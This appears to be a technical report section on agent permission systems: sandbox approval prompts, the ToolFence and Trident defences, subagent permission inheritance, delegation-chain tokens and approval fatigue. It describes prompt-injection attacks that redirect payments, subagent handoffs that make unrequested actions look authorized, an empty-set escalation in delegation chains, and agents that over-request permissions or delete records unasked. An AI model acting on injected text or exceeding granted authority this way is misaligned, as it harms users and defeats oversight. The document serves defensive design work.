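A server can also refuse a call because the user logged in too long ago, or with too weak a method. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023, RFC 9470) defines a separate error for this, `insufficient_user_authentication`. The refusal can specify which login methods the server will accept, the maximum number of seconds since the user last logged in, or both. The client sends the user to log in again and retries with the new token. For example, an online shop might require a stronger login for purchases above a certain amount.

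Suppose the clerk logs in at 9:00 and the client renews the token every hour. Renewal does not change the login time recorded in the token. If the agent tries to make a payment at 15:00 and the server requires a login within the last 300 seconds, the server refuses the payment even though the token has the right scope. After the clerk logs in again, the agent gets a token with the same scopes and a later login time.

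The new token shows that someone logged in as the clerk within the last five minutes, but not that the clerk saw the payment or agreed to it, so the check has the same weakness as sudo's timeout. A server can request a fresh login and a wider scope in one refusal. MCP doesn't list RFC 9470 among the standards it builds on, so a server can't assume that every client will recognize the error.

Bertocci and Campbell also describe how a client can keep its old tokens when it gets a new one and choose the appropriate token for each call, which would limit the effect of accumulated scopes. The invoice agent's client could open invoices with the first token and use the email token only when sending a message. This protects against a hostile invoice only if the client chooses tokens by fixed rules. If the model can call the email tool at any time and the client then supplies the matching token, the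 agent has as much authority as if the client used the new token for every call.

### Prompts at the sandbox boundary

On a developer's own machine, a sandbox usually limits what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in Codex. The sandbox mode controls what commands can technically do, and the approval policy controls when Codex has to ask for approval. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in its working directory without asking, but it asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network.

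OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists other events that trigger an approval request, such as opening a new website in the browser. Codex also asks for approval before it calls an outside tool marked as destructive, even if the tool is also marked as read-only. Those marks are only as reliable as the tool's provider. The user can approve an action once or approve that type of action, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

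The cloud version of Codex also reduces permissions during a task. Its setup phase can use the network and any secrets the developer has configured. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. A program that opens its connections and then calls pledge follows the same order.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, calls the prompt a sandbox expansion request. It appears when the sandbox has blocked a command, or when Gemini CLI detects beforehand that a command such as `npm install` needs more access. It lists the extra permissions, such as access to a folder or the network. If the user approves, the command gets those permissions "for that specific run", according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

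An agent that asks for wider permission before trying a command avoids a failed attempt, but it has no evidence yet of how much access the command needs. In a bug report titled *Agent preemptively uses required_permissions*, a Cursor user complained that the agent requested full permissions on the first attempt for commands that only read files, although the user had configured the sandbox to allow those reads. This is only one report, but a person who approves such a request gives the command far more access than it needs.

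Claude Code's sandbox has a mode that lets commands run without a prompt if they stay inside the sandbox. Commands that can't, such as those that need a network host outside the allowed list, go through the ordinary permission check, according to Anthropic. The user can answer an ordinary prompt with a standing rule, so that Claude Code doesn't ask about the same kind of action again.

Docker's agent lets the user make an even larger change from a prompt. It labels each call as safe, destructive or unknown, and the session's safety mode determines what happens to calls that no permission rule covers. Docker's *Permissions* lists four modes:

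| Mode | Safe calls | Unknown calls | Destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Balanced | Run | Ask | Ask |
| Restricted | Run | Refuse | Refuse |
| Autonomous | Run | Run | Run |

When a prompt appears, the user can press B to switch the session to balanced mode or A to switch it to autonomous. If a developer presses A when asked about installing a package, the agent can delete a folder an hour later without a prompt. Rules that deny a call still apply, as do some mandatory checks and any "always ask" rules the user has set for the session. But the mode the user chose overrides the "ask" rules that the agent's author wrote.

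This choice is harder to undo than to make. To enter restricted mode, the developer has to use a command-line option, a configuration file or a request to the program's interface, because there is no key for it. Autonomous mode also shows few further prompts that might lead the developer to reconsider. A session closed and resumed the next day is still autonomous unless the developer specifies otherwise.

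### Permissions that accumulate

Wang and colleagues at UCLA surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries on tools, files or networks, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write policies. The approval prompts usually covered a single command or call. The most common set of answers was yes, no, and a yes that the system remembers for the session or permanently.

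The survey found that the most common kind of boundary could widen during a session but not narrow. It gives four examples: Claude Code's "always allow", Gemini CLI's expansion dialog, session-wide permissions in GitHub's Copilot CLI, and the growing grants of Cognition's coding agent, Devin. It also found no product that showed users how their approvals had added up over a session. A developer who has clicked "always allow" nine times sees the tenth command but no summary of the previous nine grants.

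The researchers worked from public documentation and don't report how many of the 21 products fall into the expand-only group. The details are less certain than the general pattern. In one place they name only two products that allow permissions to be narrowed, Cursor (through its administrator policy) and OpenClaw, but an appendix adds edits to Claude Code's settings. Google's current description of Gemini CLI doesn't fit the expand-only label, because the extra access ends with the command. Codex users can now switch to read-only mode during a session. They can also list the workspace's directories with a status command, though the list is not a history of their approvals.

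Even so, the products make it much easier to widen permissions than to narrow them. The prompt to widen them appears while the user is waiting for the agent to continue. To narrow them, the user has to remember an old grant without a prompt, find the setting and change it.

### ToolFence: a refused call becomes a proposal

Two research designs from 2026 limit what a grant allows. In one, *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a language model first turns the user's request into a list of grants. The model sees only the request and trusted tool descriptions, so a hostile email can't influence the list. Each grant covers one tool and specifies where its sensitive arguments must come from, at what stage of the task the agent may use the tool, and how many times. A monitor that uses fixed rules instead of a language model then checks every call.

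Suppose a user asks an agent to pay BillPay $100. The grant allows one payment of exactly $100 to BillPay. If text on a hostile web page causes the agent to attempt a $100 payment to Mallory instead, the monitor blocks it because the recipient doesn't match, even though the tool and amount do.

The list may also leave out something the task really needs. In the invoice task, the clerk's request doesn't mention email, so the monitor refuses the agent's attempt to write to a supplier. ToolFence then handles the refusal as follows:

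1. The monitor records the call as a proposal, with its exact arguments and the current stage of the task. The agent has no new permission yet.
2. A reviewer approves or rejects the proposal. In the experiments, the reviewer was a separate language model.
3. If the reviewer approves, the monitor adds a grant that applies only to this task and has a budget, for example one email to that supplier.
4. The agent has to propose the email again, and the monitor checks it against the new grant.
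5. The monitor reserves one use before the email tool runs. If the email goes out, the use is spent. If the monitor can verify that it didn't, the use is available again. While the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved.

The last rule prevents a common error in which an agent gets no reply from a tool, assumes the call failed and sends the same payment twice.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four sets of simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of office and banking tasks, attacks on an agent running Qwen3-max succeeded 21.2% of the time without a defense and never with ToolFence. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3% with ToolFence. The agent also took 1.63 times as long to run. The researchers then removed ToolFence's parts one at a time to see what each contributed, using Llama 3.3 70B and a different set of attacks.

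| Version | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Reviews per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0 |
| Full ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 |
| No new grants during the task | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0 |
| No checks on arguments | 45.0% | 24.0% | 0.7 |
| A model reviews every call | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 |

Fixing the agent's permissions at the start reduced successful attacks by only another 0.3 percentage points, but it lowered task completion by 8.5 points, to below the rate with no defense. This is good evidence that agents need some way to gain permissions while they work. The checks on arguments improved security much more than forbidding new grants did.

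A further experiment compared narrower and wider grants, using 285 unauthorized proposals and 227 legitimate ones. On the banking tasks, a grant that named only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorized proposals. Adding a check on where the arguments came from reduced this to 85%, limiting the grant to one stage of the task brought it to 45%, and limiting the number of uses brought it to 6%. None of these limits blocked a legitimate proposal. The last two reductions are large partly because the researchers added proposals that those two limits are designed to catch, which used a grant at the wrong stage or after its permitted uses had run out. The order of the four figures is therefore weak evidence of which limit would help most against real attackers.

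The reviewer is the main weakness. When an attack spreads its instructions over many records, a harmful action can look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewer may approve permissions that are too broad. With the defense, these long attacks still succeeded 29.4% of the time on Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% without one.

ToolFence also stores the general form of an approved grant, without the names and amounts, and can reuse it in later sessions. This halved the number of reviews. Each grant is bound to one task, but if the reviewer wrongly accepts one, later tasks may get the same kind of grant without a review. The monitor will still check the new arguments.

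### Trident: one exact call, or an amendment

*Trident* (2026) leaves decisions about wider permission to a person and limits what that person can approve. An administrator writes a root policy before any task begins, and neither the agent nor the user can change it. For each task, a model writes a narrower policy from the user's request and the root policy. A second model plans the agent's actions without reading untrusted text, and a third reads that text but can't call tools.

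In the design's main example, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email about a company event. The root policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to vendors on file, and the task policy allows only one payment. There are three possible outcomes when the agent tries to pay:

- The agent pays the caterer's account on file, and the payment goes through.
- It tries to make a second payment to the same account, for a small damage fee. The root policy allows this but the task policy doesn't, so *Trident* asks the user.
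- It tries to pay a new account given in the email. The root policy forbids this, so *Trident* refuses without asking.

If the user approves the damage fee, the approval covers that exact payment once. *Trident* shows the user every argument, marks the ones that came from untrusted sources, and requires a new approval if the agent proposes an identical payment later.

A user who expects several such payments can ask in their own words for an amendment to the task policy. The model that drafts the amendment receives the user's instruction but not the agent's proposals or any text from the caterer. A program then checks the draft against the root policy, and the user confirms the result. An amendment can include a limit on uses, and it expires when the task ends.

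Let *T*ₜ be the set of calls that the task policy allows at step *t*, and *P* the set that the root policy allows. *Trident* proves that

*T*ₜ ⊆ *P* at every step,

and a computer has checked the proof. This is compatible with the subset rule, with *P* as the root grant. *T*ₜ can grow during the task, as the scopes do in step-up authorization, but it has a limit that no approval can raise.

The experiments ran four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B) on 45 tasks in which the agent has to read untrusted text to find out what to do. Depending on the model, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack. It asked for approval about once per attacked run, and only 6% to 9% of its requests showed the attacker's call. When every request was approved, at most 4.8% of the standard attacks succeeded, compared with 12.9% to 68.1% without a defense. A stronger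 attack designed against *Trident* raised this to 10%. None succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call.

No real users took part, so the last result assumes a person who never makes that mistake, though a real user easily could. Most of the attacks that succeeded when everything was approved occurred in tasks where the email determined what to do. In those tasks, the attacker's request looks much like the caterer's.

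The comparison with a system called Progent is probably more useful for designers. Progent also has a model update the agent's permissions during the task, but that model reads the results of tool calls, so an attacker can write text that leads it to widen those permissions. When the testers approved every update, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded. With all four models, Progent completed fewer tasks under attack than *Trident*. A third system, FIDES, completed 75% of the tasks with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 64% for *Trident*, but it asked for approval more often.

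As an exception, *Trident* approves a call that exceeds the task policy without showing it to the user if all the call's inputs are trusted and the root policy allows it. An agent that misunderstands its task could therefore delete the wrong records without the user's approval, even when no one is attacking it. The PocketOS agent found its token in the company's own code. If an administrator had declared that code trusted, only the root policy could have stopped the deletion.

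### How long a grant should last

These systems differ greatly in how long an approval lasts. Suppose the invoice agent has to write to twelve suppliers about missing order numbers, and the clerk approves each request.

| Duration | Example | What ends the grant | Prompts for twelve emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | *Trident*'s approval of an exact call; Gemini CLI's sandbox expansion | The call finishes | Twelve |
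| One task | *Trident*'s amendment; ToolFence's grants | The task ends or the budget runs out | One, for an amendment that allows twelve emails |
| One session | A looser mode in Docker's agent | The session ends or the user changes the mode | One |
| Until someone withdraws it | "Always allow" | Someone removes the rule | One, and none next month |

The grants in the last three rows require the same number of prompts for this task, so choosing a longer one doesn't reduce the number of prompts the clerk sees this month. Under a session grant, though, the agent can still send email when the clerk asks it that afternoon to tidy up a folder. Under a permanent grant, it can still send email next month, when it might have access to payroll files that nobody had in mind when the clerk agreed.

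To limit a grant to one task, the harness has to detect when the task ends. This is straightforward in *Trident*, because a task starts with a request from the user and ends when the agent gives its final answer or stops. It is harder in a long session with a coding agent, where people add requests as they go. If a developer says "now do the same for the other module", the harness has to determine whether this is still the same task. Treating it as a new task and letting the extra permissions lapse would be safer, but the developer would then have to approve the same things again.

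A short grant can also be very broad. When a user lets Gemini CLI run `npm install` with network access, the access ends when the command does, but until then the packages being installed can run their own scripts. Some changes outlast the grant by accident. On Windows, Gemini CLI's native sandbox puts a low security level on the files and folders it needs to write to, and Google warns that these files and folders keep that level after the session ends.

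For the clerk, an amendment that allows twelve emails to suppliers on file seems better than a session-wide or permanent grant, because it expires when the work is done and limits who can receive a message. But it wouldn't stop the agent from attaching a competitor's contract. Approving each email separately would let the clerk see the attachment before it goes out, but only if the clerk keeps reading the prompts through all twelve emails.

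## Does a subagent inherit its parent's approval?

Suppose the clerk approves twelve emails to suppliers, and the invoice agent starts two subagents to write them. The clerk didn't know about the subagents when approving the emails. The harness could give each subagent all of the main agent's permissions without a new prompt, require a separate approval for each one, or give each one only those of the main agent's permissions that it needs for its part of the job.

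The argument for copying the main agent's approval to its subagents is that dividing the work doesn't change the task. The main agent could have written all twelve emails itself without another approval prompt, and the subagents' calls pass through the same harness. Unix child processes inherit their parent's permissions in the same way. Copying also passes on restrictions, so an agent can't escape one by delegating.

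But a subagent differs from its parent in ways that may matter to whoever approved the parent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a custom subagent in Claude Code works in its own context and has its own system prompt instead of the main agent's. It can also run on a cheaper model. The clerk may have told the main agent not to contact a supplier in a dispute with the company. The subagent learns of that instruction only if the main agent passes it on, which is a reason to ask the clerk for approval again.

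Giving a subagent only some of its parent's permissions limits the damage when something goes wrong, as with the subagent that can browse supplier portals but can't open company files. By the proof of attenuation, such a subagent also has only permissions that the clerk has already accepted. It's hard to decide which permissions to give it, though. The clerk doesn't know how the agent will divide the work, so the orchestrator often has to decide, and it may itself be a language model that has misunderstood the task.

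### What agent products do

In Claude Code, subagents mostly inherit the main session's permission mode. If the main session accepts file edits automatically, skips prompts or uses a permission checker, its subagents work in the same mode, whatever their own definitions specify. A user who has turned prompts off therefore can't make one risky subagent ask for approval by setting a different mode in its definition. Anthropic warns that subagents may behave in less constrained ways than the main agent, and that inheriting the mode without prompts gives them "full, autonomous system access".

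Subagents also inherit plan mode, in which the agent explores and proposes changes before it edits anything. Anthropic designed it this way because an agent could otherwise bypass the review of its plan by handing the work to a subagent.

When the main session uses ordinary prompts, the permission mode in the subagent's definition applies. The definition can't turn prompts off altogether, but it can set the mode to one that accepts edits automatically. The subagent can then make edits without asking, even though the user has to approve similar edits by the main agent. Teams can keep these definitions in a project's shared files, so the user may not have written the one that applies.

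Tools follow a different rule. A subagent gets most of the main agent's tools unless the developer lists fewer in its definition. But the definition can connect the subagent to MCP servers that the main agent can't use directly, contrary to the subset rule. These servers are still part of the main agent's authority, because it can tell the subagent what to do with them. If a project's shared files define such a server, Claude Code connects to it only after the user has trusted the folder. The user may have done so weeks earlier, without thinking about subagents.

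According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a Codex subagent also inherits the current sandbox, and Codex reapplies any approval settings the user changed during the session, even if the subagent's own file has different defaults. A developer can mark a subagent as read-only, but a looser setting chosen during the session would presumably override that. When a subagent needs a new approval, the request shows which thread it came from, and the user can open that thread before answering. If nobody can be reached to approve the action, it fails and the parent receives the error.

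OpenAI's page says that Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks for them, so the request serves as an approval. However, Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) describes a newer "proactive" mode, in which Codex may start subagents whenever it judges them useful, without the user having to agree to each delegation. The parent's sandbox still applies, as do limits on how many subagents can run and how deeply they can nest.

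Snowflake treats a subagent more like a new party. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists subagents among the few tools for which its coding agent, CoCo, always prompts, whatever the administrator's policy or the approval mode, including "Bypass Approvals". The prompt is most disruptive when nobody is watching, because an overnight job stalls until someone responds. The prompt also comes before the subagent has done anything, so the user can judge its assigned task but not the pages it will read or the calls it will make.

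Freeact, an agent framework, asks for approval of the subagent's actions instead. According to gradion-ai's *Approvals and permissions*, a subagent's requests pass through its parent's event stream with a label that identifies the subagent, and the application applies one approval policy to the whole tree of agents. The agent waits for an answer, and if the developer has set a time limit, it treats a lack of response within that limit as a refusal. This seems more useful to the clerk than a prompt at the start, because the clerk can see what a subagent is about to do. But if the clerk permanently allows a tool for one subagent, the shared policy presumably allows it for the others too.

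### The handoff problem

A permission checker needs information about what the user asked for. In Claude Code's auto mode, the checker reads the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so tasks there "look fully authorized", as Anthropic puts it, even if the user didn't ask for them.

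Suppose the invoice agent reads on a portal that a supplier has changed its bank account. The clerk asked it only to check the invoices, but the agent tries to help by telling a subagent to update the account number in the company's payment system. If the main agent tried to do this itself, the checker would find nothing in the clerk's request about changing payment records. When the subagent tries it, the checker finds an explicit instruction to make the change, which looks like it came from the user even though it was the main agent's idea. This can happen without anyone changing a permission.

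A handoff to a subagent can also lose restrictions. If a user tells the main agent "don't push" (don't upload code), auto mode's checker blocks attempts to push. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the checker rereads such limits from the conversation at each check and doesn't store them as rules. A subagent has a separate conversation, which may not include a limit if the main agent doesn't pass it on. A deny rule is safer because it applies to both the main agent and its subagents.

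Auto mode checks a subagent's work at three points:

1. Before the subagent starts, the checker reads the task that the main agent has written for it. The instruction is still recognizable as the main agent's choice, so the checker can compare it with the user's request and block the delegation.
2. While the subagent works, the checker reviews its actions under the same rules as the main agent's.
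3. When the subagent finishes, the checker reviews its full history of actions and its final report. If the checker finds a problem, the harness adds a warning to the report and delivers it anyway.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code also suspends any rule that always allows subagents, because such a rule would let delegations skip the checker. The check on the delegated task requires version 2.1.178 or later. Earlier versions reviewed only what the subagent did and what it sent back, which made it easier for an unapproved idea to be mistaken for an order.

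Anthropic doesn't say why the check at delegation can block the subagent while the check at return only warns, but the timing probably explains it. At delegation, the subagent hasn't done anything yet, and the main agent can still look for a safer approach or ask the user. By the time the subagent returns, its actions have already taken effect. Discarding its report wouldn't undo them, and the main agent might not find out that the subagent had, for example, changed a bank account number. Discarding the report would also waste good work whenever the checker raised a false alarm.

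A warning protects less than a denial, because the main agent still reads the suspect report and may follow hostile instructions in it. But the checker continues to review the main agent's later actions, judging them against the clerk's own messages. It doesn't see the subagent's report, so the report can't influence it directly.

### One budget for several agents

Limits on individual agents don't limit the task as a whole, so two agents that are each allowed one purchase can make two in total. In general, *k* agents with a limit of *b* actions each can take up to *k* × *b* actions.

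A shared counter doesn't fix this if the agents merely read it before they buy. In Wei and Xiong's example, a task allows one flight booking, but two subagents working at the same time can both see that nobody has booked yet, and then both book. They propose a shared ledger in which an agent has to reserve part of the budget before it acts.

| Step | Shared counter, read before buying | Shared ledger with reservations |
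|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subagent A reads that nobody has bought a flight | A reserves the one flight |
| 2 | Subagent B reads the same | B tries to reserve a flight, and the ledger refuses |
| 3 | A buys a flight | A buys the flight, and its reservation becomes a purchase |
| 4 | B buys a flight, so there are two | B can't buy, so there is one |

Let *B* be the task's budget, *r* the amount reserved and *c* the amount spent. The ledger accepts a new reservation of size *x* only if

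*r* + *c* + *x* ≤ *B*.

A completed purchase moves *x* from *r* to *c*, which leaves their sum unchanged. A failed purchase releases *x*, which reduces the sum. Since *r* and *c* both start at zero, *r* + *c* never exceeds *B*, and therefore neither does *c*. This holds for any number of subagents, as long as the ledger handles one reservation at a time.

Wei and Xiong give each purchase a key that stays the same on every attempt. If an agent gets no reply and tries again, the booking service can recognize the repeat and avoid making a second purchase. As in ToolFence, a purchase with an unknown outcome still counts against the budget.

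A budget for each task doesn't limit total spending, because splitting the work into *n* tasks with a budget of *B* each allows spending of *nB*. Wei and Xiong therefore propose also limiting each user's total spending across all tasks. In one of their proposed tests, an attacker splits a goal into tasks that spend $5 each, and the overall limit is $50. The system passes if it refuses the eleventh task.

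The orchestrator could split the twelve emails evenly, allowing each of the two subagents six. This keeps the total within twelve without a ledger. But if one subagent has to contact eight suppliers, it will run out while the other still has emails left. A shared ledger avoids this, but every agent must be able to reach it and must stop when it can't. Neither method checks what the emails contain.

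### Credentials for chains of agents

Within one harness, a program can record which agent started which. This is harder when the main agent passes work to an agent that another company runs. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is a standard for such exchanges. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, found that A2A doesn't reveal who started a chain of delegation or which agents are in it. A service that issues credentials therefore can't tell who an agent is requesting them for. An agent in the middle of the chain can also keep a credential that passes through it and reuse it later.

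Version 1.0.0 of A2A lets an agent pause during a task and ask for authorization. The request travels up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification deliberately doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If a clerk approved a delivery company's agent's request to see a contract, the permission could cover one contract for today or every contract indefinitely, depending on the software.

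Several proposals would give each agent in the chain a token whose permissions it can narrow but never widen. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, describes a token that lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. As with macaroons, any holder can make a narrower token without contacting the issuer. The invoice agent could give a subagent a token that only allows it to email one supplier.

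The service that receives such a token has to check the whole chain. IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), another draft, explains that if an agent in the middle can widen a grant or extend its expiry date, the limits set at the start never reach the service. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), verification works back from the last token to the root. At each step it checks the signature, whether anyone has revoked the grant, and whether the grant stays within the one it came from. It never relies on an earlier result, so revoking a grant in the middle of the chain also disables every grant that came from it.

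A small design choice can undermine these checks. In *NostrAgent* (2026), each agent's set of permitted resources must be a subset of its parent's, but an empty set means that there is no restriction. Suppose the clerk limits the first agent to invoices, that agent passes on an empty set, and the next agent grants access to contracts:

{invoices} → ∅ → {contracts}

The empty set is a subset of {invoices}, so the first delegation passes the check. The second passes because the agent making it now has no restriction, so the last agent can open the contracts. *NostrAgent* acknowledges that a chain loses its earlier limits on resources and actions in this way. The clerk's limit would hold if the system treated the empty set as "everything" and intersected the sets along the whole chain, as Tallam's architecture does with agents' permissions. *InterSAGE* (2026) also uses intersections to narrow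 delegated authority.

Checking a delegation chain takes very little time. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report on cA2A, an extension of A2A with credentials whose permissions narrow at each delegation, in which verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop. The tests covered 5,400 generated chains, and cA2A rejected credentials that an attacker had replayed or moved from one chain to another.

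Two other designs had larger but still modest overhead. The Agent Identity Protocol in *AIP* (2026) added 2.35 milliseconds in a working multi-agent system, or 0.086% of the total response time. Each link in its chain took 340 to 380 bytes. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), full protection took a median of 5.1 milliseconds and 3,870 bytes, including a signature on every request. The measurements aren't directly comparable, but the delays all seem too small to justify skipping the checks.

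Wei and Xiong argue that the cryptography already exists, but agents lack a shared vocabulary for what a token limits. Suppose a user allows an agent to send one summary to a manager. By the time the request reaches the mail service, the permission may have become the scope `mail:send`, which omits the restriction to the manager. The service can then confirm that the token is genuine and that nobody has widened it, and still deliver the summary to a stranger.

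### Passing security events along the chain

A chain of valid credentials can also outlast the reasons for trusting it. If someone takes control of the main agent after it has delegated work, its subagents still hold valid tokens. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a model that passes news of such events up and down the chain. It distinguishes *D*, the most an agent may do under its delegation, from *E*(*t*), what it may do at time *t*. An event can shrink *E*(*t*) and a recovery can restore it, but always

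*E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*.

In one example, a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, which may read and write a protected resource. A monitor then reports that A is no longer fully trustworthy. Under one possible policy, C can no longer write to the resource but can still read it. C keeps the same credentials, because a policy program outside the language model decides what C may do at each request.

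Events in a subagent can also affect what its parent may do. Suppose a subagent in the invoice task reads a hostile portal page and a monitor detects it. The policy could stop the main agent from sending email based on that subagent's work, while a second subagent continues to add up invoices. For more serious events, the model has a "jail" mode that permits only a short list of actions, or none. These restrictions protect more firmly than the warning in Claude Code because they don't depend on the main agent heeding them.

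The model relies on another system to detect the event, and it can't undo actions an agent has already taken. Khan and Syed haven't measured how well it works or how much it slows agents down. By default, the model denies a request when required information about an agent's condition is missing or out of date. An attacker therefore can't restore an agent's permissions by blocking the monitor's reports, but an ordinary monitoring failure could stop a legitimate task halfway through.

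## Do people judge well when they are asked again?

A new approval request protects the clerk in the invoice task only if the clerk notices when something is wrong with it. The largest test of how well people notice problems in an agent's requests is Anthropic's, published in August 2026 to explain why the company was making its permission checker the default in Claude Code on most plans.

### One dangerous command

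Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

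The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The permission checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the checker would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the checker alone.

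The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many approval requests. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to make the swap. If it didn't, the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why about five out of six testers approved a dangerous command early in a session.

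The testers were probably less careful because their own work was not at stake. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt) describes a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Developers working on their own code might therefore catch more than 13.6%, although deadlines could have the opposite effect.

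The experiment also used only one kind of prompt, a command that anyone who read it properly should have refused. It didn't test requests where the right answer depends on what the user wants. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers and the checker refused harmless commands in the study, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Even so, these limits probably don't account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points for commands of this kind.

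Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use, among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users and their tasks may explain some of the gap.

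### Commands and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. It is more worrying given the experiment, in which people approved 86% of the commands they should have refused.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the contrast with commands as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They might do so because plans come up less often and describe the work in ordinary language, while a command's effects can be hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py`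 looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

The two rejection rates may also measure different things. A user may reject a safe plan because they want the agent to use another library. A plan also contains many choices, so users have more to dislike. The 39% rejection rate is good evidence that people read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. Testing that would require planting a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic's vendor did with a command.

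Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic's figures are 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these percentages cover all active users or only those with rules. If they cover only users with rules, about a quarter of all active users have given the agent almost unlimited use of the shell. In addition, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

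Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. That warning applies to a harness that turns nine quick approvals into a standing rule.

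### Android permissions and browser warnings

Researchers had documented the same problem on phones long before language models. When Android still asked for every permission at installation, Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 more install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. Each survey respondent saw three permission warnings and chose what each one would let an app do. Only 3% got all three right. In both studies, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know the permissions existed.

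However, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time they had canceled an installation because of its permissions. The researchers suggested that these users could protect others by writing reviews. This wouldn't work for the clerk, because nobody else receives the same request from the same agent.

The record for browser warnings is more encouraging. In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt used data reported by the browsers themselves to follow more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The warnings concerned sites that spread malicious software, sites that impersonate others to steal passwords (phishing), and connections that might not be private (SSL warnings). They measured how often people continued to the site anyway:

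| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection may not be private | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most browser warnings of five of the six types, but they clicked through most of Chrome's connection warnings. Those warnings shared some features with an agent's permission prompts. They were often false alarms and came back on every visit, whereas Firefox could remember a user's decision to continue. People also clicked through the most common type of connection error faster and more often than the rarer ones, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as fatigue. Technical skill didn't seem to help. Linux users, who are probably more skilled on average, continued past 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 7.1% for Windows users.

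Google then redesigned the connection warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested the new version on users of Chrome's early releases in the summer of 2014 and reported the results in *Improving SSL Warnings*. With the old warning, people stayed away from the site 30.9% of the time. New wording in the old layout raised this only to 32.1%. When the researchers also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced", the rate rose to 58.3%. After the general release, it rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later.

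The redesign changed what people did but taught them little. In a separate survey, 49.2% identified the threat from the new text, no better than guessing between the two answers offered. This is acceptable for a browser, because turning back is nearly always the safe choice and the designer knows that in advance. Most people also saw no more than one such warning a month. An agent's permission prompt can come up dozens of times a day, and the right answer is usually yes, so a bright blue "Deny" button would mostly stop legitimate work.

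### Showing what the action would do

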